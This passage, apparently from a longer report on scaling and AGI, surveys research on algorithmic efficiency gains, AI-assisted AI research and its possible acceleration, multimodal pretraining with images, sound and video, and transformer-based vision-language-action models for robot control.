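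A second study moved from text prediction to benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the ECI. They then assumed that a model's score depends on its training compute in a simple way:

C = k log F + b

C is the capability score, F is the training compute, k is the slope that measures how much the score rises with compute, and b represents the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes that a developer trained with the same recipe. There was enough data to do this for three generations of Meta's Llama, which had an average k of 0.168. With k fixed at that value, b could be calculated for every other model, and among the leading ones it rose by 0.297 a year. Raising the score that much with compute alone would take about 6 times as much compute, or e^(0.297/0.168).

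This result is very sensitive to k. Llama 2 alone gives a gain of 4 times a year and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20, because extra compute helped less within the Llama 3.1 family, and the method counts any improvement that compute doesn't explain as algorithmic progress. Across the three families and their margins of error, the estimate ranges from 1 (no progress) to 50. Ho and colleagues distrusted the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to drop it.

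The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published much higher estimates in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each level of benchmark score, it drew a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that score with less compute than any earlier model had. The compute needed fell by a factor of 16 a year on the median line, and by a factor of about 60 when the lines were averaged with weights chosen by judgement. For the following year, MIRI expected a factor of 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

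Much of the difference arises because MIRI measured "catch-up", meaning how quickly developers can match a level somebody has already reached while using less compute. They can do this partly by distillation, which is training a small model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's ability for 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. A developer trying to reach a new level has no stronger model to copy. The Rosetta Stone study left out distilled models because compute spent elsewhere, such as on the teacher, could distort the link between a model's score and the compute used in its own final training run. The catch-up rate is therefore much more useful for estimating how soon others could train an AGI after the first one exists than for estimating when the first one will arrive.

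The estimates also cover different years. MIRI's period includes the first reasoning models, and Epoch AI has estimated that reasoning reduces the training compute needed on some science and mathematics tests roughly tenfold. But reasoning models also use more compute when they answer, which a tally of training compute leaves out. Trends drawn through only a few models can also be implausibly steep. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year. Epoch AI's best guess was a gain of 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and it warned that the number might change from day to day.

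Small differences in the yearly rate matter because they compound. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year, so algorithmic gains of 3 or 6 times a year would raise effective compute by 15 or 30 times a year, or 3,375 or 27,000 times over three years. A 10,000-fold increase, the step from GPT-4 to the largest run that Epoch AI considered feasible by 2030, would take 5.7 years with compute alone, 3.4 years at the lower combined rate and 2.7 years at the higher. Across the full range of 1 to 50 times a year for algorithmic gains, the three-year increase in effective compute would run from 125 times to 16 million times.

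### Gains that appear only at scale

Multiplying the two rates assumes that a better method saves the same share of compute in a small run as in a large one. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this by trying to account for the historical gain as the combined effect of individual improvements. The 2024 estimate implies that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The team took a small modern transformer and replaced its components one at a time with older versions. These components included the optimiser, which turns prediction errors into parameter changes, and the code that gives the network each token's position in the text. They then measured how much extra compute the altered network needed to reach the same loss.

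Most of the newer components improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Because the gains overlapped, all the changes together, including the move to the transformer, made training only 7.9 times more efficient at this small scale, compared with 21.7 times if the separate gains are multiplied.

In experiments that varied the size of the networks, the transformer's advantage over LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) grew with scale. LSTMs, the leading design for language before 2017, read text one token at a time and carry forward a running summary. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Based on the fitted curves, the gap was about 77 times at the scale of 2017's models. But the curves for a modern transformer and an early one were almost parallel, so the refinements since 2017 helped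 about equally at every size tested.

The Chinchilla correction also matters more in larger runs, because OpenAI's earlier advice on balancing parameters and text was nearly right for small networks but became more wasteful as they grew. Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical size for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, the move from LSTMs to transformers improved efficiency by a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction by 3.7 and everything else by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. At 10¹⁶ FLOP the total was around 20, less than the 32-fold improvement in chips that Moore's law would give over ten years.

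According to Epoch AI, the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so these extrapolations extend about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. Developers have also spent years learning to tune large transformers and almost none tuning large LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. When the team varied the difference between the slopes by a quarter in either direction, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the total. But 22,000 is about 6.5 times 3,360, and the experiments didn't test better data, an obvious candidate for the rest.

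In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared the gains from better training recipes with those from better text. They picked a published recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They then trained networks on combinations of the two, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better text improved efficiency 12-fold over the period, while better recipes improved it 3.7-fold. Together they improved it only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, well below the 44-fold expected from multiplying the two gains.

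Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models hardly mattered. Much of that work kept large runs from breaking down, which let developers use more compute, and a small test doesn't measure that benefit. They also suspect that careful selection of text helps small networks more than large ones, which have capacity to spare. Most of the collections they tested came from the same archive of web pages, and there is a limit to how far a developer can filter a fixed archive.

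### What happens if compute grows more slowly

Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples each year while compute grows fivefold. If the two are independent, slower growth in compute leaves the tripling intact. At the other extreme, efficiency triples only because compute grows fivefold, so the gain shrinks when compute growth does. Under a power law, efficiency then rises as compute to the power 0.68, and the two cases diverge as follows:

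| Yearly growth in training compute | Growth in effective compute, gains independent of scale | Growth in effective compute, gains fully dependent on scale |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 15 times | 15 times |
| 2.5 times | 7.5 times | 4.7 times |
| None | 3 times | None |

The truth probably lies between the last two columns. GPT-5 scored 12 points more on the ECI than GPT-4.5 with less training compute, which would be hard to explain if every gain required a larger run. But Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of their reconstructed gain, on a logarithmic scale, to the two scale-dependent changes. If that pattern continued, a shortage of power or chips would slow both compute growth and algorithmic progress, and forecasts that hold the rate of algorithmic progress constant would be too optimistic.

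A shortage of compute could also make good ideas harder to find, because a method that helps only in large runs may look ordinary, or even harmful, in a small test. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team reviewed past advances and found that the largest ones had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Cunningham and colleagues suggest, more hopefully, that developers found methods that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. Researchers with a fixed amount of compute would have more reason to look for methods that suit it, though nobody knows how many such methods exist.

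The switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72% of the reconstructed gains on a logarithmic scale, and it was a change of architecture, the kind of step AGI won't need if the scaling argument is right. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers becomes 63% more efficient each year relative to an LSTM, but stays about twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer. So the rapid progress since 2012 doesn't show that refinements to the transformer will keep multiplying efficiency by 3 or 6 each year. Much of any such gain would have to come from better data and reinforcement learning.

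### AI that works on AI

Developers might also find improvements faster by having AI do more of the search. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic adds to its codebase, and that the company's engineers produce about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Anthropic staff surveyed for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model, estimated that AI sped up their work about fourfold. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on such agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.

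These figures come from the companies and mostly measure activity. More code and bigger bills don't show that the compute needed for a given capability is falling faster. Cunningham and colleagues think Anthropic's fourfold figure is very likely too high. They report that technical workers in another survey estimated a gain of 1.4 to 2 times.

Cunningham and colleagues ask what it would take for progress to keep speeding up with no additional people or chips. Better algorithms produce a more capable model, the model adds to the research effort, and the research finds better algorithms. This loop sustains an acceleration if the product of three numbers is above 1:

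- The return to research: growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by growth in research effort. Both have been about threefold a year, so the ratio of their logarithms is 1.
- The effect of algorithms on capability: about 6.5 ECI points for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency.
- The effect of capability on research: the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point.

Each point must therefore add more than 1/6.5, or about 15%, to research effort. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. To estimate how much each point actually adds, the economists compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. If AI gave researchers no help then and a fourfold speed-up now, each point added about 9%. That is below the threshold, though they expect the effect per point to be rising.

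The threshold depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is disputed. At 6 times a year instead of 3, with everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to 9–10%. At Epoch AI's guess of 10 times, it falls to about 7%, and the loop would already sustain itself. Two things could raise the threshold. Researchers' time is only part of what research needs, so a fourfold speed-up in their tasks increases the total effort less than fourfold. And if past gains came partly from larger training runs, the calculation overstates how much research contributed. In a note published by METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, two of the economists called the calibration "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

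Even a real acceleration could stall. If training has two steps that use equal compute and AI eliminates the compute needed for one, overall efficiency only doubles. Experiments need chips as well as ideas, and one estimate is that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. AI also improves fastest at tasks where a program can check the result. Cunningham and colleagues therefore consider it plausible that AI will get much better at optimising code and benchmark scores while judgement, or the ability to learn efficiently in new surroundings, improves more slowly. AI may be well suited to choosing training data, because it can train small models on different texts and compare them. Patel and Han credit this point to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt.

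Revenue could relieve the shortage of chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds a loop in which more capable AI raises economic output, which pays for more research. In the paper's simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to a "singularity", or growth without limit, within six years. The simulation assumes full automation, but Anthropic wrote of its own progress in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), "We are not there yet, and recursive self-improvement is not inevitable."

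## Does training on images, sound and video make a model more capable?

Better methods let a model learn more from the same text, while images, sound and video would add other kinds of data. Supporters of scaling hope that training on this data will let a model accept more kinds of input, such as a photograph of a leaking tap. They also hope it will help the model reason about questions in plain text, because pictures will have taught it how the world behaves. There is good evidence that training on images lets a model use images, but much weaker evidence that it improves reasoning in text.

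### From pixels and sound waves to tokens

The simplest way to turn a picture into vectors is to cut it into patches, as Gato did. In experiments at Apple for *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) resized each picture to 224 by 224 pixels and cut it into 256 squares of 14 by 14. Each square holds 588 colour values, three per pixel. A single layer of multiplications turns these into a vector as long as a word's, and the transformer has to learn the rest of the image processing itself.

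A second method uses an encoder, a separate network already trained on images, to turn the picture into vectors. One common encoder, SigLIP 2, learned from captioned pictures, so its vectors reflect what a picture shows as well as its colours.

To generate pictures the way it generates text, a model needs a fixed vocabulary of picture tokens. Neither method provides one, but a learned codebook does. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023) used an encoder that turns each small area of a picture into a vector and finds the closest match in a list of 8,192 learned vectors. The match's number in the list becomes the token. A picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 colour values but only 1,024 tokens, and a decoder can turn the tokens back into a picture with some loss of detail.

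Sound works in much the same way. Aghajanyan and colleagues used HuBERT, a speech network that learns by filling in hidden stretches of recordings. They sorted its internal vectors into 2,000 clusters, so each second of speech became 50 cluster numbers. For video, *Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) took one frame per second and treated each as a picture.

Tong and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, also trained their network to produce pictures without a codebook. During training, a program mixes the vectors of a real picture with random noise, and the network learns which way to move each value to get back to the picture. To produce a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and adjusts the values in 25 steps.

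### Attaching an encoder or training one network

In late fusion, engineers train an image encoder and a language model separately, connect them with a small layer that translates the encoder's vectors for the language model, and continue training on pictures with text. In early fusion, one network learns from image patches and words together, using almost all of its parts for both.

Shukor and colleagues tested whether late fusion, the usual choice, was better in itself or just convenient. They trained 457 models, most with 0.3 to 4 billion active parameters, on mixtures of captioned images, web pages with pictures, and plain text. All of the models took pictures as input but produced only text. When both designs started from random parameters, early fusion did slightly better in small models and about equally well in larger ones, so late fusion had no inherent advantage. Early fusion also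 trained faster and used less memory. After further training on questions about pictures, models with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 47.6 with early fusion and 46.8 with late fusion.

The loss fell with compute at nearly the same rate as it does for text alone:

| Model and test data | Exponent of loss against compute | Fall in loss from ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, text | −0.048 | 10% |
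| Early fusion, text | −0.042 | 9% |
| Early fusion, web pages with pictures | −0.046 | 10% |
| Early fusion, captioned images | −0.061 | 13% |
| Early fusion, average | −0.049 | 11% |
| Late fusion, average | −0.049 | 11% |
| Early fusion with mixture of experts, average | −0.047 | 10% |

In the formula with separate terms for model size and data, the early-fusion exponents were 0.301 for parameters and 0.335 for tokens, compared with DeepMind's original values for text of 0.339 and 0.285. Because the two exponents are close, the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate, as with text. The fit also predicted the loss of an 8-billion-parameter model reasonably well, but Shukor and colleagues leave open whether it holds for very large models.

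Mixtures of experts lowered the loss further for the same number of active parameters, though large dense models gradually closed the gap. Without being assigned a token type, some experts learned to process mostly image tokens and others mostly text, especially in the first and last layers. This learned specialization worked better than a fixed rule that sent all image tokens to an image expert.

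Late fusion remains common because it reuses language models that were expensive to train. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) describes it as the design of most vision-language models. Shukor and colleagues compared their early-fusion models with one that started from a language model already trained on over 2 trillion tokens. The models trained from scratch caught up on image captions within 100 billion tokens, but could need up to a trillion to catch up on text and on web pages that mix text and images.

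Adding pictures late in training may lead a model to make less use of them. In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), researchers at Meta and Oxford varied when images entered the training. Networks that first saw pictures late tended to guess from what they had learned about language and relied less on what was in the picture, which the researchers call "vision laziness". This doesn't contradict the Apple result, which concerns where pictures enter the network rather than when they enter the training.

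### Do the modalities help one another?

Gato left this question open, since broader training helped it on some tasks and not on others. Aghajanyan and colleagues put the question into a formula. Suppose that half the training tokens are speech and half are text. If the two had nothing to do with each other, the loss of a joint model would be the average of the losses of two separate models. Anything above or below that average is interaction:

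joint loss = average of the separate losses − C + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

C is the largest possible benefit of combining the two kinds of data. The last two terms are the penalty for competition, which arises because both kinds share one network and training run. N is the number of parameters, D is the combined number of tokens, and each pair of modalities has its own constants. The penalty shrinks as N and D grow but C stays the same, so for any pair with a positive C, the benefit should outweigh the penalty once N and D are large enough. Aghajanyan and colleagues call this point the competition barrier.

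"Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models" calculates the least compute needed for one model trained on both speech and text to match separate models. The answer was a model of 28 billion parameters trained on 45 billion tokens, which by the usual 6ND rule takes about 7.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, a fortieth of what GPT-3 took. The researchers then trained a model with 30 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, and it did better than the separate models, as predicted. That is encouraging for the scaling argument, but the test covered only one pair. The result is also an average, so speech or text could have got worse while the other improved.

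Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, measured separately how text, images and sound each affect the learning of the others. They ran 268 experiments using mixture-of-experts models with up to 8.3 billion total parameters. Images and text interfere with each other. In a mixture of a trillion text tokens and 100 billion image tokens, the images cancel the benefit of about 50 billion text tokens, and the network predicts text as if it were about 4% smaller. Sound has no reliable effect on text or images, but images interfere strongly with the learning of sound, and text interferes mildly. Sound also loses the most from sharing a network. When sound makes up a tenth of the mixture, the network predicts it only as well as a network with a fifth of the parameters would.

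Much of the conflict between text and images comes from image generation. When Khandelwal and colleagues fitted image description and image generation separately, they found that text helped the network with the first but hindered it with the second. The Meta and Oxford team found that text helped with both. They held the visual data at 50 billion tokens and added up to 200 billion tokens of text, and the network improved on every group of visual tests, including image generation. Differences in design might explain the disagreement. The Meta and Oxford networks learned to generate images by removing noise and kept separate blocks for text and image tokens, whereas Khandelwal and colleagues' network predicted codebook entries and used shared experts.

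### Does seeing improve reasoning in text?

Training on text clearly helps a model with vision, at least with understanding pictures. The scaling argument would gain more if training on vision helped with text. Tong and colleagues trained one network on 520 billion tokens of text, and others on the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of other data. The network that also trained on silent video predicted ordinary web text about as well as the text-only network, or very slightly better. Adding captioned images made predictions slightly worse, and the researchers suspect this was due more to the captions, which don't read like normal prose, than to the pictures. On a second, less familiar collection of text, every network trained on a mixture did a little worse than the text-only network.

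*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* reports the same pattern for benchmarks. Scores on 11 language tests, most of them about common sense and simple reasoning, dropped slightly as the share of captioned images rose, and training the networks to generate images made no difference. The networks were small, with 2.3 billion parameters, and a benefit could still appear at larger sizes. So far, though, training on photographs and video has mostly taught networks about those media.

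The best evidence on the other side is *Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which compared two ways of training models on the same collection of scientific PDFs. One group of models trained on text that software had extracted from the PDFs, about 80 billion tokens. The other group trained on images of the pages, about 20 billion tokens, and learned to predict the encoder's vector for the next piece of the page. Both groups then had the same final training and answered the same questions in plain text.

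| Test, text only | Qwen 3.5, extracted text | Qwen 3.5, page images | Llama 3.1, extracted text | Llama 3.1, page images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 83.9 | 85.1 | 60.6 | 62.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 76.2 | 79.3 | 43.9 | 47.1 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 89.6 | 90.2 | 23.7 | 24.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 15.7 | 16.7 | 6.8 | 7.2 |

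The page images gave slightly better results on all four tests, and also with the two other models that Zhang and colleagues tried. *See the Text* (2025) found something similar on a smaller scale. A model with 3 billion parameters improved more on plain-text tests after training on instructions shown as images than after training on the same kind of instructions in text.

These results provide little evidence about whether looking at the physical world improves reasoning. A page image contains the words as well as the equations, tables and diagrams that text extraction garbles, and the advantage of page images was largest on pages with many of these. On pages that were mostly prose, the two methods performed about equally well. Zhang and colleagues have shown that text extraction loses useful information. That is a good reason to train on page images, but it doesn't establish the claim about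 tap water and falling cups.

In the final stages of training, reasoning practice in text alone can also make a model better at reasoning about video and sound but worse at perceiving them. *Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning* (2026) found this in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that takes in text, images, sound and video. The paper proposes doing most of the reasoning training in text, then restoring perception with a smaller amount of audio and video. If this approach works for larger models, text remains the more efficient way to teach reasoning, even to a system that can see and hear.

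### How much data do images and video add?

Epoch AI estimated that 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens could be available in 2030, including images, sound and video. That is about 1.3 to 67 times the roughly 300 trillion tokens of public text.

Much of this uncertainty comes from how many tokens engineers choose to use for each picture or hour of video. The three caption collections that Shukor and colleagues used hold about 3 billion pictures, or 768 billion tokens at 256 tokens each. Aghajanyan and colleagues had only 600 million pictures but used 1,024 tokens for each, so they counted 614 billion. The count for video varies even more because it also depends on the frame rate. At 256 tokens a frame, an hour of video comes to 921,600 tokens at one frame a second and about 22 million at 24 frames a second. Someone talking for that hour at 150 words a minute would say about 9,000 words,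 or 12,000 text tokens.

A network therefore tends to learn less from a token of video than from a token of text. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so most of the tokens repeat what the network has just seen. Much of what is new is detail that no network can predict, such as the exact grain of a gravel path. Khandelwal and colleagues' fit suggests that even a perfect predictor would be left choosing among about 290 equally likely tokens in their image data, compared with about 7 in text. LeCun's objection to training networks to predict pixels starts from this kind of unpredictable detail. In text, by contrast, the writer has already selected what mattered.

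Video can relieve a shortage of data, but training on it adds to the compute required, because the network does as much arithmetic for a video token as for a text token. Tong and colleagues concluded that vision needs far more data than language for a network of a given size. But Khandelwal and colleagues found the same even balance between network size and data for both, so the question is unsettled.

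Repeating visual data also helps less than repeating text. Training on the same text up to four times is almost as good as training on new text. For images, Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that the second pass was 63% as useful as fresh data, the third 23% and the fifth 3%. Sound did somewhat better, at 43% for the third pass. They caution that the mixture-of-experts design may partly explain these declines, because such models overfit more quickly than dense networks.

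It also matters whether the data are paired. In *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) trained small networks on pictures of handwritten digits and recordings of spoken ones. Some answers required only the picture or only the sound, but one, the last digit of the sum of a written and a spoken number, required both. Separate pictures and recordings helped with the easier answers but never with the sum. The network did no better than chance on the sum until it had seen about 2,900 different pairs, shown about 40,000 times in all. These are toy problems, far from the scale of a commercial model, but they suggest that training on silent video and unrelated text won't teach a network to combine them. They also suggest that video with its own soundtrack, or a diagram with its explanation, is more useful for training than its token count implies.

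### Solving problems by drawing, and failing at easy ones

In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) tested whether Veo 3, Google's video generator, could do tasks it had not been trained for, as GPT-3 had done with text. They gave it a starting picture and a written instruction, and it produced an eight-second clip. It could outline objects, find edges and edit pictures, and it could sometimes trace a path through a maze or complete a symmetrical pattern. It did better than Veo 2, announced about half a year earlier.

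Wiedemer and colleagues acknowledge that for some tasks the solution probably came from a language model, which rewrites the user's instruction before the generator starts. They tested the two as a single system. Tong and colleagues offer cleaner evidence that video teaches something about space. Their network learned to predict a camera's view after a given movement, mainly from general training data such as ordinary video and less from recordings made specially for navigation.

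Models that can answer questions about pictures have had trouble with much simpler visual tasks. *BabyVision* (2026) contains 388 problems that rely on early visual skills and need almost no language. In January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 49.7 on it, below six-year-old children and far below the adult average of 94.1. Google released that model in November 2025, so newer models may do better.

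A later paper, *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* (May 2026), reports a similar result. It introduced VisReason, a test of 1,505 questions about everyday scenes in which seeing and working out the answer are hard to separate. It found substantial gaps between models and people, and letting the models reason for longer brought limited benefit. This weakens the case that reasoning training will also fix problems with vision, because a longer chain of thought can't recover a detail that the network never took in. Neither test proves a permanent limit, since each covers only the models available at the time, and later models often improve quickly on tests where earlier ones score half marks.

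### Spiegel's case against multimodal AGI

Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student in computer science at Brown University, thinks adding modalities is the wrong way to build AGI. In *AGI Is Not Multimodal*, published by The Gradient in June 2025, he argues that a true AGI must handle physical problems such as repairing a car or untying a knot, and that combining models of text, images and actions won't produce such a system in the near term.

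His case begins with language. People know that "The fridge is in the apple" is absurd because they know how big fridges and apples are. A language model could reject the sentence without any concept of size, by learning a special rule about which word may come first. With enough text, it could learn such rules for nearly everything and seem to understand the world, though it would have learned only patterns of symbols.

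Spiegel thinks adding pictures doesn't fix this, because engineers train a module for each modality and map all of the outputs into one shared space of vectors. A shared vector leaves out details, which separate decoders for text and images then fill in, each according to its own training. So the model has no single concept of an apple, only pieces of one that may be inconsistent. The division into text, images and actions is also a human assumption. He finds this ironic, since supporters of scaling like to cite Rich Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", that general methods which exploit computing power beat those with human ideas built in. He also says that training on human output copies finished concepts and doesn't teach a system to form new ones.

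The strongest reply to the complaint about glue is that it applies mainly to late fusion. An early-fusion network has one set of layers, one training objective and few parts reserved for any one modality, and Shukor and colleagues found that it works at least as well as late fusion. Spiegel wanted specialised processing to emerge by itself, and it did in Shukor and colleagues' mixtures of experts. He also suggested that a model should read text by looking at it, which is close to what Zhang and colleagues did, with good results. He was right about the direction on these points, but ordinary transformers were enough. However, the networks at Meta did better with separate blocks for text and images, so some built-in division still helps at that size.

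The evidence on symbols is more mixed. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) reports that language models trained only on text already pick up a good deal about how things look, and need little visual training to use it. This suggests they learn more than rules about word order. But the paper also shows that a model can learn to answer questions about pictures it hasn't seen, by exploiting how the questions are worded, the kind of shortcut Spiegel describes.

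Better ways of combining modalities don't answer Spiegel's points about physical skill and new concepts. He proposes that a system should learn by acting in its surroundings, with one perceptual system for everything it sees and one action system for writing, handling objects and moving about. Gato already had such a shared action system, but it learned mostly from recordings, and Spiegel's objection to learning from recordings would apply however many modalities they contained.

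## How is a transformer made to control a robot, and does it improve with scale?

Spiegel doubts that recordings can teach physical skill, but most current robot training relies on them. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", and outputs robot movements. Engineers start with a vision-language model, a network already trained on pictures and text, and train it further on recordings of robots or people at work. They hope that a model that already recognises cups and shelves will only have to learn how to move.

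### Writing movements as tokens

Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) made robot commands part of the vocabulary of a pretrained vision-language model. It represents each movement value by the number of the bin it falls into, as Gato did, but Gato was trained from scratch.

Suppose an arm needs seven values at each step: three for how far the hand moves, three for how far it turns, and one for the gripper. The engineers let the hand move up to 5 centimetres and turn up to 30 degrees in either direction, and they use 256 bins, numbered from 0. Each bin is then about 0.4 millimetres or 0.23 degrees wide. A person steering the arm moves the hand 2 centimetres forward and 1 centimetre down, turns it 15 degrees about the vertical axis and closes the gripper:

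| Value | Movement | Token |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | 2 cm | 179 |
| Sideways | 0 cm | 128 |
| Up | −1 cm | 102 |
| Tilt to the side | 0° | 128 |
| Tilt forward | 0° | 128 |
| Turn about the vertical | 15° | 192 |
| Gripper | Closed | 255 |

The training example contains the camera image, the instruction and these seven tokens, and the network learns to predict the tokens as it learns to predict words. When the robot is working, the model produces seven tokens and a program replaces each with the middle value of its bin, so the hand moves 2.01 centimetres instead of 2.

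This method needs no new loss or network parts, but it is slow because a transformer produces tokens one after another. In *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained LingBot-VLA to plan 50 steps at a time for two-armed robots, some of which need 16 numbers per step. At one token per number, a single plan for those robots would take 800 tokens.

### Producing a whole movement at once

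LingBot-VLA and many other recent models avoid this by adding an action head, a second network that produces all the numbers in a plan together. The plan is called an action chunk, and it covers a short series of future commands. The vision-language model that feeds the action head is called the backbone. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleVLA*, describe a typical design, from Chinese universities and the robot company Galbot:

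1. The backbone processes the camera images and the instruction.
2. The action head reads the backbone's vectors, along with the current position of the robot's joints.
3. The head starts with a chunk of random numbers and turns it into commands in four steps.
4. The robot carries out some or all of the commands, and the cameras supply new images.

The head learns step 3 by flow matching. A training program takes a chunk A from a recorded demonstration and a chunk ε of random noise, picks a number τ between 0 and 1, and mixes the two:

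A_τ = (1 − τ)ε + τA

The head sees the mixture and has to predict the direction from the noise to the demonstration:

loss = average of ‖v(A_τ, τ, Z, s) − (A − ε)‖²

Here v is the head's prediction, Z is the output of the backbone and s is the state of the robot. Suppose one command in the demonstration is 2 and the noise is −1. At τ = 0.25 the mixture is −0.25, and the correct prediction is 3. A working robot has no demonstration, so the head starts from noise alone. If the noise is −1 and the head predicts 3 each time, four steps of 0.25 in τ change the value to −0.25, 0.5, 1.25 and then 2. Tong and colleagues' network produced pictures in much the same way.

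Flow matching can also handle demonstrations that disagree. If half the demonstrators move the hand around a cup to the left and half to the right, a network that learns a single best answer tends towards the average, which runs into the cup. With flow matching, the head can produce either path, depending on the noise it starts from.

Control speed matters because a robot that waits for commands has to stop or carry on with an outdated plan. The need for 20 commands a second had kept Gato small. Producing commands in chunks relaxes this limit, because the backbone runs only once per chunk. ScaleVLA's backbone has 552 billion parameters, about 470 times as many as Gato, yet it produced a chunk of eight commands in 216 milliseconds, or about 37 commands a second. It needed four Nvidia H200 chips to do this, while the smaller backbones needed one each.

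A robot can receive more commands per second without reacting faster. If a part slips just after the cameras take a picture, the robot can't respond until it receives a chunk based on a newer picture. In Yu and colleagues' test on a real robot, each chunk took 384 milliseconds to arrive.

### Does a larger backbone help?

To find out, Yu and colleagues attached the same action head to backbones with 2 to 552 billion parameters. They froze the backbones, so robot training changed only the head, and used the same demonstrations for each. All but the last of their tests took place in simulation:

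| Test (success rate in %) | 2 billion | 8 billion | 32 billion | 552 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop tasks, 5 demonstrations each | 39.4 | 60.6 | 61.2 | 77.4 |
| Same tasks, 50 demonstrations each | 85.6 | 88.6 | 95.2 | 95.4 |
| Tabletop tasks with changed objects or surroundings | 23.3 | 31.3 | 30.1 | 45.1 |
| Unfamiliar kitchens, 100 demonstrations each | 42.8 | 45.6 | 43.3 | 54.9 |
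| Two-handed tasks, varied objects | 37.1 | 38.1 | 38.1 | 42.1 |

The three smaller backbones are versions of Nvidia's Cosmos-Reason2, except in the last two rows, where the 32-billion-parameter backbone is Alibaba's Qwen3-VL. The largest is DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a mixture-of-experts model.

The largest backbone helped most when demonstrations were scarce, but part of its lead came from learning faster. Every model in the first row was trained for 5,000 steps. With 40,000 steps on the same five demonstrations, the 2-billion-parameter backbone reached 69.6%, closing about four-fifths of the gap. More training did not fully close the gap on a set of longer tasks, where it reached 55.2%, compared with 71.8% for the largest backbone after 20,000 steps.

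The gains are also uneven. Under changed conditions, going from 8 to 32 billion parameters made no improvement, and Qwen3-VL scored lower with 32 billion parameters (22.8%) than with 2 billion (29.3%). The next step up, to 552 billion, added about 15 points. This pattern is odd if size is the cause, and the models also differed in other ways. DeepSeek's model is newer, comes from a different developer with different training data, and passed 568 tokens to the action head in the kitchen test, while the others passed 212. It also doesn't use all 552 billion parameters, because it is a mixture of experts and ScaleVLA reads it after 20 of its 40 layers.

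These experiments give good evidence that a better vision-language model makes a better robot controller, but weaker evidence that size is the reason. The first finding still supports the scaling argument, because it means progress on general models can carry over to robots.

In a small real-robot test, a two-armed robot had to pick up a phone charger, pass it from one gripper to the other and plug it into a power strip. It succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts with the largest backbone and in 4 of 10 with the 2-billion-parameter one. If the two backbones were equally good, the 13 successes would split at least this unevenly about 6% of the time. When the researchers moved the charger or the power strip further than in most of the training data, the robot succeeded in 8 of 15 attempts with the largest backbone and in 5 of 15 with the 2-billion-parameter one.

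Yu and colleagues also tried the backbone of π0.5, a much smaller model already trained on a large amount of robot data. It succeeded 8 times out of 10 and 7 out of 15, almost as often as the largest backbone, so robot data can make up for much of what a stronger general model provides. On recorded movements kept out of training, the largest and the 2-billion-parameter backbones made nearly the same average error, 0.0094 and 0.0095. As with language models, robot models with similar prediction errors can differ in ways that matter in use.

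### Does more robot data help?

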